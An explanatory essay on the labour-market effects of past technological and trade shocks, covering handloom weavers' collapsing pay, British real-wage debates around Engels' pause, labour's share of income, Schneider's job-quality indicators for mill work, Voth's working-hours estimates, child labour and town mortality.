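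The most detailed study of this kind, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), is about trade rather than automation. It examines American areas whose factories faced a surge of Chinese imports after 2000. It uses employment records and census data to follow workers from 2000 to 2019, including those who changed industry, moved away or stopped working, and compares areas that made many of the goods China was exporting with areas that made few.

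The exposed areas lost manufacturing jobs and did not get them back, but after 2010 growth in other industries more than made up for the loss. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, a summary of the same research, puts the overall gain in employment at 2 percentage points by 2019. Many of the new jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and medical services, which tend to pay less than other industries for similar workers.

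Former factory workers took very few of the new jobs. Autor and colleagues attribute almost all of the recovery to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to end up without work or in a lower-paid job. Most kept working, but on average they never fully made up their lost earnings. They were also less likely to move to another area.

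The number of people employed in these places recovered fully, but the employment rate did not. If an area goes from 1,000 adults and 700 jobs to 1,100 adults and 720 jobs, the number of jobs rises by 3 per cent while the employment rate falls from 70 to 65 per cent. Autor and colleagues found that employment in the exposed areas grew, but the population grew more. The employment rate doesn't identify who is out of work, so they had to follow individuals to find out.

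Imports differ from machines in ways that could make the outcome worse. Many of the job losses came from factories that closed altogether, whereas an employer who buys a machine still needs some people to run it. The customers' money also went to producers abroad. The study compares areas with one another, so it doesn't show how many jobs the United States lost or gained overall. In Germany, where exports to China also grew strongly, total losses were smaller. But research reviewed by Autor and colleagues found that German workers in the exposed industries had slower earnings growth than comparable workers elsewhere.

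### One year, a working life and a generation

The measured size of a worker's loss depends on the period covered. If someone loses their job to automation, spends a year without work, and then earns 10 per cent less than before until they retire at 65, a measurement covering only the first year leaves out all the earnings lost to lower pay.

| Age when the job ended | Loss after one year | Loss by age 65 | Loss as a share of all remaining pay |
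|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 year's pay | 4.4 years' pay | 13% |
| 55 | 1 year's pay | 1.9 years' pay | 19% |

A study that stopped after a year would record the same loss for both workers and miss most of what the younger one would eventually lose. After forty years, both would have retired, and a count of the workforce would show no loss. Part of the apparent recovery in long-run employment figures comes from the retirement and death of people who did not recover. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, accept that new technology has created more jobs than it destroyed over the last two centuries. They add that some workers still became unemployed or found their skills worth less, and that the damage may have lasted into the next generation.

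A short follow-up of displaced workers can mislead if it has no comparison group. In 1933 the US Women's Bureau published a survey of 78 telephone operators in two cities, a year after they had lost their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross report that 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, often for less pay, after a spell without work. The other 27, or 35 per cent, had no job. That figure is not comparable with the 7-point gap in employment that Feigenbaum and Gross found for older operators after ten years, because the gap is measured against similar women, many of whom also stopped working. Only 57 per cent of all the older women they followed had jobs ten years later. The survey had no comparison group and took place during a depression, so some of the 27 might have been out of work anyway.

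Some of the ten-year results are encouraging. The switch to dialling did not push the typical operator who kept working into a worse-paid occupation. It raised the risk of such a move by only 10 percentage points, and many women faced that risk anyway. The young women who became secretaries instead of operators lost little.

Children sometimes did better than their displaced parents. By 1820 a handloom weaver earned about a quarter less than a cotton factory worker, so a weaver's child could expect to earn more in the mill than at the loom. It is uncertain whether most of these children rose any further. Long (2013), in *The surprising social mobility of Victorian Britain*, linked fathers and sons across the censuses from 1851 to 1901 and found far more social mobility than earlier researchers had, and only slightly less in the 1850s than in the 1970s. This suggests that the loss of a father's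 trade did not necessarily hold his sons back for long.

Zhu (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Like Father Like Son?* that errors in census records make fathers and sons look less alike than they were. A census records a man's occupation on one day, and the entry may be wrong or describe a temporary job. Zhu corrected for this by using a second record of the father's occupation, which raised the estimated link between father and son from 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.4, if a father's status was half the average, his son's expected status would be 24 per cent below average and his grandson's about 10 per cent below. At 0.65, the figures are 36 and 25 per cent, so much of the disadvantage would remain two generations later.

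Long and Zhu both studied English families in general, not families that had lost work to a machine. Fathers pass on schooling, connections and a place to live as well as income, and a man who loses his trade to a machine doesn't lose all of these. The estimates might therefore exaggerate how much of a displaced worker's loss reached his children. Historians could test this more directly by using the fathers' occupations in baptism registers to identify the sons of handloom weavers. They could then link those sons to their own entries in the 1851 census and compare them with the sons of men whose trades had not yet been mechanized. This wouldn't work for hand spinners, because the registers didn't record their work.

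## Pay during mechanisation

A handloom weaver whose pay had collapsed still counted as one worker in a headcount. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives the best-documented pay figures, which the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910. They are in old pence, at 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weaver's weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Factory worker's weekly pay |
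|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 90,000 | 121 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 126,000 | 124 pence |

In 1806 a weaver earned about twice as much as a factory worker, but in 1820 a weaver earned a fifth less than a factory worker. (Acemoglu and Johnson put the 1820 gap at more than 25 per cent because they measure it as a share of the weaver's pay.) Between 1806 and 1820 the number of people working in cotton rose by 34 per cent, while their combined weekly pay fell by 28 per cent, from about £229,000 to £164,000.

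### The weavers' boom and its end

Weavers' pay was unusually high in 1806 because spinning machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased demand for weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 hours with Crompton's mule around 1780, and about 300 with power-assisted mules around 1795. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports from Wood's data that a weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830.

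Weavers' money wages were the same in 1830 as in 1770, but they bought less because prices had risen. Measured from 1805, wages had fallen by 73 per cent. The later starting date better reflects what happened to the people involved, because most of them joined the trade during the boom, and there were only about 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780.

The power loom cannot have caused most of the early fall in pay. Average pay for all cotton workers, at home and in factories, dropped from about 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815 and 108 in 1820. More than half of that drop came by 1815, yet only about 3,000 people wove in factories in 1813. A likelier cause is that people kept joining the trade while its pay fell, because weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment. The war with France also disrupted exports. Power looms spread quickly only in the 1820s, when they pushed weavers' pay down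 further.

Wood's weekly pay figures depend on an assumption about how much each weaver wove, because merchants paid by the piece. Weavers seem to have worked longer hours to make up for falling rates, in which case their hourly pay fell even more than their weekly pay. Accounts of a golden age before 1800, when a weaver supposedly earned 40 shillings (480 pence) for four days' work, are hard to reconcile with Wood's figures, but they may describe the best-paid weavers or whole families.

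Much of the other evidence comes from a parliamentary committee of 1835. It met because weavers were petitioning for help, which gave them reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline. The committee also worked out how much food a weaver's weekly income would buy, averaging the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The average fell by 63 per cent, from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. This measure is crude because potatoes are so cheap by weight that they dominate the average. Acemoglu and Johnson think real wages fell further, to about a quarter of their golden-age level.

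The weavers' costs did not fall as fast as their pay. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833, a fall of 77 per cent. The money left for food and clothing after loom repairs, rent and similar expenses fell by 83 per cent.

### Average real wages

Most British workers were not weavers, so the weavers' losses don't show what happened to pay in general. Economic historians usually measure that with the average real wage, which is pay adjusted for changes in prices. According to Crafts, the average real wage rose between 1780 and 1840 by 12 per cent in Charles Feinstein's series, 18 per cent in Robert Allen's and 46.5 per cent in Gregory Clark's.

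Clark, Feinstein and Allen agree that real wages hardly changed before 1815. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 51 per cent according to Clark, 25 per cent according to Allen and 21 per cent according to Feinstein. They disagree mainly about prices after 1815, since they broadly agree on how much money workers earned (Allen uses Feinstein's figures).

Bread accounts for a good part of the difference. Feinstein gave bread and flour about 30 per cent of a working family's spending. Clark at first gave them 18.5 per cent, partly because he used a 1734 pamphlet that Allen considers political propaganda. Clark later raised the figure to roughly Feinstein's level. He still calculated bread prices from wheat prices, because he suspected that bakers had changed the quality of their loaves, which would make the recorded bread prices misleading.

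Allen used the recorded bread prices. He pointed out that they were for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined, and that better milling and more competition could have made bread cheaper relative to wheat. Clark replied that he could not predict the recorded prices from the cost of the ingredients, even after allowing for bakers' other costs. But he had no direct evidence that the loaves got worse, so Allen's argument is stronger. Allen accepted some of Clark's improvements, including a series of rents that tenants actually paid, but his combined index is still much closer to Feinstein's.

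Estimates of real wage growth also depend on which workers are counted. The economic historians Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda used farm wages, adjusted for the changing population of each county. Acemoglu and Johnson report that these wages rose in real terms between 1770 and 1833 by 8 per cent using Allen's prices and 13 per cent using Clark's. Clark's own wages and prices give a rise of 40 per cent over the same years. Although the debate has mainly been about bread, most of that gap must come from the difference in wages.

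### Allen's account of Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared Feinstein's estimate that real wages rose by 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840 with a 46 per cent rise in output per worker. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

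He attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. Better technology lets each worker do more, which in his model has the same effect as adding workers. If the country does not build mills, machines and houses as quickly, capital becomes scarce and its owners earn a higher return. Employers in the model also find it hard to replace capital with labour, so the owners' share of national income rises. The owners save and invest part of their profits until there is enough capital for the new technology, and wages then start to grow as fast as output.

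Allen then ran the model with one cause removed at a time. When productivity grew only at its pre-industrial rate, there was no economic growth and no rise in inequality. When the population stayed constant, wages nearly kept up with output, because the country did not have to equip so many new workers. Rapid population growth was therefore necessary for the pause but not enough to cause it alone, since wages rose after 1860 even though the population grew just as fast.

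The model matches the historical figures well, partly because Allen set it up to reproduce the division of income in 1770 and 1860. Only the years between those dates and after 1860 test it. The model's value also depends on whether the historical figures are right, because if labour's share of income did not fall, much of what the model explains did not happen.

### Slow pay and slow productivity

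Crafts accepts that wages lagged behind output, but thinks the gap was small. Popular accounts have often compared Allen's 46 per cent rise in output per worker with Feinstein's 12 per cent rise in wages, which makes output grow almost four times as much as wages. Crafts redid Allen's calculation by the same method, corrected the arithmetic and got 39 per cent. Newer estimates of national output also give about 38 per cent. Using those estimates, Allen's real wages and a start in 1770, Crafts finds that output per worker had risen by 44 per cent by 1840 and real wages by 27 per cent, so output grew about 1.6 times as much as wages.

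He mainly argues that there was little growth to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the trades associated with the industrial revolution, employed only 13.4 per cent of workers even in 1851. Britain's steam engines produced about 165,000 horsepower in total in 1830. Crafts estimates that steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

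The wage record looks better when population growth is considered. Before industrialization, the British economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13 per cent a year, which left it about 35 per cent larger than the sustainable rate would have made it. In earlier centuries each extra 1 per cent of population had lowered real wages by about 0.7 per cent, so Crafts would have expected them to fall by about 25 per cent. They rose by 11.6 per cent instead. This is a good argument against blaming machines for the low average wage growth, provided the old relationship between population and wages would still have held.

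Building on Crafts's work, The Economist adds that wages grew at least as fast during Engels' pause as in the fifty years before, and that war and tariffs on imported grain kept food expensive. It concludes that "the villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines". The tariffs, called the Corn Laws, lasted until 1846, and real wages did grow faster from about then. Allen thinks war and tariffs may have been incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. But a model can fit the past while leaving out a real cause, and expensive food surely reduced what wages could buy.

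Food prices can't explain the fall in weavers' pay, however. Before any adjustment for prices, their pay fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, while factory workers' wages rose slightly.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made a similar case in December 2025. Its article *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* lists Britain's war debts, a run of bad harvests and slow productivity growth as reasons for low pay. These are fair points, but the article contains errors about its sources. It attributes the phrase "Engels's pause" to Engels and treats that as a reason to distrust the idea, although Allen coined the term in 2009. It also repeats a claim from ITIF (2020) that labour productivity growth had reached only about 0.8 per cent a year by 1860. Crafts's figure for growth in output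 per worker between 1830 and 1860 is 0.92 per cent a year. The 0.8 is the top of his range for growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after allowing for extra labour, capital and land.

ITIF also quotes an unnamed article in the *Economic History Review*, which found that workers' gains after 1820 were even larger than optimists had thought. The article seems to be a 1983 paper by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, who concluded that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Feinstein's research fifteen years later was largely a response to such estimates, and most historians now accept a much smaller rise.

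### Which prices to compare pay with

Whether wages lagged behind output also depends on which prices one uses to adjust them. Ignoring the cost of cotton, suppose a mill worker earns 10 shillings a week for making 10 yards of cloth, which sells for 2 shillings a yard. A new machine then doubles output to 20 yards, competition halves the price to 1 shilling, and the wage stays the same. If the price of bread hasn't changed, the worker can buy no more bread than before. But the mill still takes in 20 shillings a week for each worker and pays half of it in wages.

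In this example productivity doubled, the worker's living standard barely changed, and the employer's share stayed the same. The gain went to people who bought cloth, many of whom lived abroad. The worker bought cloth too, but clothing made up only about 8 per cent of a working family's spending in Allen's index.

Economists adjust money figures for price changes using a price index called a deflator. A cost-of-living index covers what workers bought, mostly food. The GDP deflator covers everything the country produced, including machinery and cloth for export. Crafts adjusted the same money wages with each index. In this table, each figure for 1770 is 100.

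| Measure | 1800 | 1830 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 113.8 | 124.7 | +9.6% |
| Wages adjusted for the cost of living | 109.3 | 114.3 | +4.6% |
| Wages adjusted by the GDP deflator | 104.2 | 124.3 | +19.3% |

Over these thirty years, wages grew half as fast as output per worker when adjusted for the cost of living, and twice as fast when adjusted for the price of British output. The cost of living rose by 14 per cent relative to output prices, mainly because manufactured exports became much cheaper. Between 1801 and 1840, the amount of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44 per cent.

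Adjusting wages with a cost-of-living index shows whether workers could buy more, while adjusting them with the GDP deflator shows whether workers received a smaller part of what the country produced. Neither result corrects the other. The Economist confuses the two when it says that the growth in workers' purchasing power looks even more remarkable with the GDP deflator. That deflator can't measure their purchasing power because it includes goods they did not spend their wages on, such as exported cloth and steam engines. The magazine has a stronger case when it uses the gap between the two measures to argue that the problem was the cost of living.

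### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If *w* is the average money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price of output and *Y* the quantity of output, then

labour's share = wL ÷ pY = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

Labour's share falls when wages, adjusted for the price of output, grow more slowly than output per worker. The formula works only if *p* is the price of output. In 2009, Allen had to use the cost of living instead because nobody had published suitable annual estimates of the GDP deflator. Crafts later redid the calculation with new deflator estimates. He took his starting figure for 1800 from Allen, so their results for that year are the same by construction.

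| Labour's share of income | Allen, 2009 | Crafts | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 60.9% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

In Crafts's series, labour's share is about the same in 1860 as in 1820, apart from a temporary rise around 1850. The only lasting fall came before 1800, when wages adjusted by the GDP deflator lagged. Crafts argues that any Engels' pause in labour's share was shorter and shallower than Allen thought, and came in the late eighteenth century, before steam power mattered much.

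Allen had partly anticipated the objection about prices by also calculating labour's share directly from money incomes, which needs no deflator. He found a fall from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841, so his difference with Crafts comes from the estimates of national income as well as the deflator. But Allen's later work supports Crafts. In 2019 he used tables from the period showing the incomes of different social classes, and estimated the share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. On present evidence, a large fall in the share between 1800 and 1850 looks unlikely.

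In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent of national income between 1770 and 1860, while rent to landowners fell from 22 to under 9 per cent. He describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich. Labour's share was stable, so the increase in profits' share did not come from workers as a group. That stability doesn't establish The Economist's claim that the average employer treated workers "reasonably fairly", because an unfair division of income can also be stable.

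### Men hired by the year

Most wage series start from a day's pay and assume about 250 working days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired for a whole year. These men often received food and lodging as well as cash. The historians valued the food and lodging at the price of a basket of basic goods for one adult, including bread, meat, beer, cloth, fuel and rent, then calculated how many such baskets a man's total income would buy.

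| Decade | Baskets, men hired by the year | Baskets, day wages for 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1780s | 2.89 | 2.37 |
| 1810s | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| 1840s | 3.83 | 2.71 |

Between the 1780s and the 1840s, real income rose by 33 per cent for men hired by the year, compared with 14 per cent for day wages. Some of the difference reflects a longer working year. Almost all of the rise for men hired by the year came after the 1810s, so even on this more favourable measure, income barely grew for about thirty years. Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that the gap between workers and capitalists was smaller than historians had thought, though they still estimate that labour's share of income was lowest during industrialization.

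The series includes few payments from the period that matters most, with only between 20 and 69 for each decade after 1800, compared with 152 for the 1780s. It always counts food and lodging as worth one basket, so they keep their value however expensive bread becomes. That is realistic for a man who ate at his employer's table, but day labourers had no such protection, and by 1871 only 16 per cent of hired farm workers lived with their employers.

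Humphries and Weisdorf argue that day labourers must have earned about as much in a year as workers on yearly contracts, or they would have switched to such contracts. At the ordinary day rate of the 1840s, earning that much would have taken 353 days of work, but a year has only 313 days excluding Sundays. Higher harvest pay would reduce the number of days needed, but many labourers probably earned less than the men in this series. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's wage data, or Clark's, to Feinstein's.

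Women's pay needs its own series because it did not simply follow men's. Humphries and Weisdorf's earlier study, *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, compared women's daily wages with what women earned on yearly contracts. It found that during the industrial revolution, women who could not work long hours fell behind men and also behind women who worked full-time. Mothers of small children would often have been in that position. A men's series leaves out both groups of women, and an average of the two would hide the difference between them.

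### Who disappears into the average

The average real wage can rise while a large group of workers loses most of its pay. Handloom weavers made up about 4 per cent of British workers in 1820. If 4 per cent of workers lose 60 per cent of their pay and everyone else gains 3 per cent, the average rises by half a per cent, assuming they all earned the same to begin with. Wage changes also varied between actual trades. By Clark's figures, the money wage of a building craftsman rose by 17 per cent between the 1800s and the 1820s, and that of a farm worker by 8 per cent. Coal hewers in Northumberland earned slightly less in 1822 than in 1800–02.

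Wage rates also leave out days without work. If a labourer's daily pay rises by 10 per cent but he finds work on 225 days instead of 250, he earns 1 per cent less over the year. A series that multiplies day rates by a fixed number of days will show a rise of 10 per cent. This error would be worst in years when work was scarce, such as those after 1815. Women who could find no work at all had no wage, so they do not lower the average.

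Unpaid family work makes the weavers' pay before the collapse look better than it was. Weavers' children wound yarn onto bobbins and checked the cloth for faults, and weavers' wives often took a turn at the loom, but the merchant paid only for the finished piece. There may have been about 50,000 such helpers. If there was one for every four weavers, the 240 pence of 1806 comes to 192 pence per worker. The factory worker's 121 pence was for one person's labour, so on that basis the weaver earned about 60 per cent more, rather than about twice as much.

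For many other families, men's wages make the change look better than it was because they leave out what women used to earn. Suppose hand spinning brought in a fifth of a labourer's household income, the husband earned the rest, and the spinning then disappeared. If his real wage rose by 12 per cent, as Feinstein's average did between 1780 and 1840, the family would still be 10 per cent poorer. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that a couple with three children needed 3.25 baskets a year. Even a man hired by the year could not earn that much until the 1820s, and by then machines had already replaced most hand spinning.

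## Hours, safety and control over work

Suppose a woman stops spinning at home and goes to work in a cotton mill. A headcount records one job lost and one gained, and a wage series records a rise in pay. Neither shows that she now works about 69 hours a week instead of 48, that the machine sets her pace, or that she breathes cotton dust all day. (A headcount also misses that the new job involves 44 per cent more hours of work than the old one, so it can understate how much labour the mills used.)

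These are differences in job quality, the features of a job that matter to the worker, such as pay, hours, safety, security and control. A lost job and a new one cancel out only if they are alike in all of these.

### What past workers valued

Researchers now measure job quality mainly with surveys, but the main European survey began only in 1990. *Job Quality in History* (Schneider, 2025) instead uses a set of Historical Job Quality Indicators, built from evidence of what workers in the past cared about. The working paper, *Good Jobs and Bad Jobs in History* (2023), gives the fullest account of the method.

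He looked at why workers went on strike, petitioned or left their jobs, what they demanded compensation for, and which kinds of work employers had to pay extra for. He included a feature of work if workers valued it, it gave them more freedom to live as they wished, and historians could expect to find evidence of it. This produced eight indicators: pay, working hours, stability of earnings, accident risk, long-term health risk, control over the work, intensity (how exhausting the work is) and repetitiveness.

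Much of his evidence on preferences comes from American workers in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A Suffolk spinner in 1770 may have had different priorities, though she very likely cared about injury and exhaustion.

Schneider measures pay as the number of baskets of goods a week's earnings would buy, and hours as those actually worked. He adjusts the basket for whether men, women or children usually did the job. He scores the other six indicators from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, using written criteria. For control, a 5 means workers decide how, where and when to work, and a 1 means a supervisor decides everything. For accidents, a 3 means minor injuries are common but serious ones are rare. He keeps a score the same from one decade to the next unless there is evidence of a change.

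An earlier version, Schneider's *Good jobs and bad jobs in history* (2022), outlined how to combine the indicators into a single index. He later decided against it, partly because the weights would reflect the researcher's own preferences. A single number would also hide cases where a worker gains pay but loses control over the work.

### Spinning at home and in the mill

Schneider applied the indicators to British spinning between about 1760 and 1830. He used more than 4,000 records of factory pay and working time from account books, along with mill rules, parliamentary evidence and memoirs. This table gives the working paper's results for four jobs. A piecer was a child who joined broken threads, and a mule operative was usually a man.

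| Indicator | Hand spinner, 1770 | Water-frame worker, 1830 | Mule operative, 1830 | Little piecer, 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay, in baskets | 1.13 | 3.43 | 9.86 | 3.30 |
| Hours a week | 48 | 69 | 66 | 69 |
| Stability of earnings | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Accident risk | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Long-term health risk | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Intensity | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repetitiveness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

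The water-frame worker, usually a woman, could buy three times as much with a week's pay as the hand spinner of 1770. Some of the gain came from longer hours, but her hourly pay was still about twice as high. Her earnings were also steadier. But her work was more tiring and more dangerous, and she had almost no say in how she did it.

Mill owners enforced their control with fines. The Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire fined workers for "being saucy" and for calling through the window to people in the street. Samuel Oldknow, another mill owner, charged a shilling for swearing, more than a day's pay for the average water-frame worker of 1790. A spinner working at home could stop to look after a child or bring in the harvest, but she had work only when a merchant supplied her with fibre. In their British Academy article, Humphries and Schneider compare this arrangement to a zero-hours contract.

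Accidents usually happened when a belt or gear caught someone's hand, hair or clothing. Figures from Stockport and Manchester in the 1830s and 1840s suggest that between 1 and 2.5 per cent of workers a year had an injury that needed medical attention. At those rates, a worker who stayed ten years had a 10 to 22 per cent chance of at least one such injury. Fires were another danger. In East Cheshire, an area with only 15 mills, five fires destroyed mills between 1819 and 1856.

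Some scores rest on weaker evidence than others. Hand spinners get a 5 for accidents because Schneider found no serious ones in court records, but women's work at home left few records of any kind. Still, a spinning wheel was unlikely to cause severe injuries. Much of the medical evidence on cotton dust is from later in the century or from the carding rooms, which were dustier than the spinning rooms. Several of the worst stories about exhaustion and beatings come from an 1832 parliamentary committee under Michael Sadler, who was campaigning for shorter hours and chose witnesses to support his case. The evidence on fines and hours is stronger because much of it comes from the mill owners' own papers.

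Inequality in conditions also grew. The mule operative's pay bought nearly three times as many baskets as the water-frame worker's, and he had far more control. This included control over children, as he hired the piecers, set their pace and sometimes beat them. Men took most of the best jobs. Schneider's comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth in inequality, because it gives all hand spinners a single set of scores but divides factory workers into several occupations. The single set hides differences among hand spinners, such as those in workhouses having much less freedom than those at home. But no group of hand spinners earned close to what the mule operative did.

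Schneider finds that the factories brought a large rise in pay to people who had been very poor, but also injuries, exhaustion and supervision by an overseer, often to the same person. Optimistic accounts that cite only wages and pessimistic accounts that cite only the harms are incomplete. Schneider's indicators describe only people with jobs, so they leave out women who lost their spinning work and found no other.

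Jenny spinners briefly earned far more than hand spinners while still working at home with as much control over their work. Schneider puts their pay at 18 pence a day in 1780, or 9 shillings for a six-day week, though witnesses told Parliament that year that it had already fallen to between 4 and 6 shillings a week. Even 4 shillings was more than twice what a hand spinner earned. Higher pay therefore did not require a factory at first, but competition from larger machines soon ended this kind of work.

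### A longer working year

Working hours also increased outside the mills. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, estimated them from criminal trials in London and the north of England, where witnesses often mentioned what they were doing when they saw a crime. If 45 per cent of witnesses were at work and people were awake 16 hours a day, the average person worked 7 hours and 12 minutes a day, counting Sundays and holidays. Voth gave extra weight to times of day with few witnesses so that the hours with the most crime would not dominate the result.

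By this method, men worked 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. The increase from 1760 to 1830 is 780 hours, or 30 per cent. Voth's text gives 23 per cent, an error that probably comes from dividing by the 1830 figure instead of the 1760 one.

These extra hours alone can raise a man's yearly pay by 30 per cent. At 2 pence an hour, he would earn 5,152 pence (about £21 10s) for 2,576 hours and 6,712 pence (about £28) for 3,356 hours. If prices rose by 10 per cent over the same period, the real value of an hour's pay would fall by 9 per cent, but a researcher who looked only at real yearly pay would report an 18 per cent improvement.

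Voth made a similar adjustment for the country as a whole. Consumption per person grew by 0.38 per cent a year between 1760 and 1831, or about 30 per cent in total. After he subtracted the value of the lost leisure, growth was at most 0.05 per cent a year, or under 4 per cent in total. He counted all the extra work as a loss of free time that people valued, though some may have been short of work in 1760 and glad of more.

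The size of the increase is uncertain. Voth had only 194 witnesses for 1830, and his 95 per cent range for the rise since 1760 runs from 138 to 1,422 hours. Shopkeepers probably appear too often among the witnesses, because thieves steal from shops while the owner is at work. Gregory Clark, reviewing Voth's book *Time and Work in England, 1750-1830*, reports a rise of 30 per cent by 1800 but only 20 per cent by 1830. These estimates are for men, and trial records suggest that London women's hours of paid work rose by only 3 to 10 per cent between the 1750s and 1830.

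Machines may not have caused most of the increase. In Voth's breakdown by sector, yearly hours in manufacturing fell slightly, from 3,614 in the mid-eighteenth century to 3,430 in 1830, while hours in trade and services rose from 2,510 to 3,340. The samples are too small to establish that manufacturing hours fell, but nothing in them suggests that the increase came from factories. In London the length of the working day hardly changed, but men worked more days because Monday became an ordinary working day and many holidays disappeared.

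Working hours later fell. The economic historian Mark Koyama, in *Koyama on Working Conditions During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the working year at about 2,755 hours by 1870, still slightly more than Voth's figure for 1760.

### Children at work

*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) cites figures showing that children under 13 made up about 20 per cent of textile workers in 1835. From 1844 the law limited children aged 8 to 12 to six and a half hours of factory work on most days, combined with three hours of school. In a count of jobs, one of these "half-timers" would equal an adult who worked nearly twice as long.

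Official counts also missed many of these children. A study by You and Tertzakian matched age certificates and school records from two large cotton firms to the 1851 census, and found that the census missed about a third of the children working in factories.

In *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution*, the historian Jane Humphries (2012) used 617 memoirs by working men to study children in all kinds of work. She found that child labour increased in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, both in the new factories and in older trades. Boys born during the industrial revolution started work before they were 10, on average. Men who wrote memoirs were not typical, and the sample leaves out girls, but few other sources follow children from home into work.

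Other historians disagree about the trend. Clark Nardinelli used parliamentary inquiries to argue that child labour was already declining from the start of the nineteenth century, and Peter Kirby doubts that work by very young children was ever widespread. Some of the disagreement may come from looking at different workplaces. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (Galbi, 1994) found that children's share of cotton factory jobs fell significantly before effective laws arrived in the early 1830s. The first mills employed mostly children because adults without factory experience were not very productive there. As more adults gained that experience, mills could hire them instead. Children's share of mill jobs could therefore fall while more children worked in agriculture, mining and small workshops.

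In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, Humphries writes that factories were not the most violent workplaces, because employers there could also discipline children with piece rates and the threat of dismissal. Violence was more likely against orphans whom the parish had sent to an employer, and in isolated places where an adult's pay depended on a child's speed. Most children in the memoirs worked because their fathers had died, left or earned too little to support the family. Even young children could earn 10 to 20 per cent of a man's wage, which they gave to their mothers.

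### Deaths in industrial towns

Many factory jobs were in towns where people died young. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, calculated life expectancy at birth from the deaths of 1841. It was 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. These figures allow for age differences between the populations, which Edwin Chadwick's average ages at death did not.

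Conditions in the large towns probably got worse before they improved. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in provincial cities of over 100,000 people fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. The earlier figure is less certain because England began to register deaths nationally only in 1837. In England as a whole, life expectancy rose from about 35 years in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1830s.

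Machinery did not cause all the early deaths in these towns. Liverpool was a port with few cotton mills, and its people died mainly of diseases that spread through crowded housing and dirty water. A tailor in Manchester faced many of the same risks as a mill worker, so Schneider rightly leaves these risks out of the indicators that describe a job. But a family that moved from a village to a mill town for work was also exposed to the town's health risks, which were greatest for small children.

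### Thompson's argument

The historian E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that debates about wages and prices missed much of what workers had fought over. He thought that people could consume more and still be less free. A 2026 Financial Times column, *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, quotes his remark that some of the bitterest conflicts were about issues "not encompassed by cost-of-living series". He meant health, working hours, child labour, security and independence. In the early 1830s, for example, textile workers campaigned for a ten-hour day, potters opposed payment in goods instead of money, and many trades demanded the right to form unions.

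Thompson may have underrated pay. Schneider's survey of strikes and resignations found that workers in many periods fought over wages too, and nobody can tell which conflicts were the most bitter. But Thompson's main point does not depend on which were. Even a price index with accurate bread prices cannot measure the loss of a free Monday or the arrival of an overseer.

One reply is that workers accepted these conditions in return for higher pay. Gregory Clark, for example, has argued that workers put up with factory discipline because it raised their output and so their wages. Economists call extra pay for unpleasant work a compensating differential. By this argument, if workers could choose freely, those who entered the mills must have thought the money was worth it.

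Higher factory wages are proof of progress only if they more than made up for the danger, dust and discipline of the work. Only the part of the increase beyond that amount was a gain for workers.

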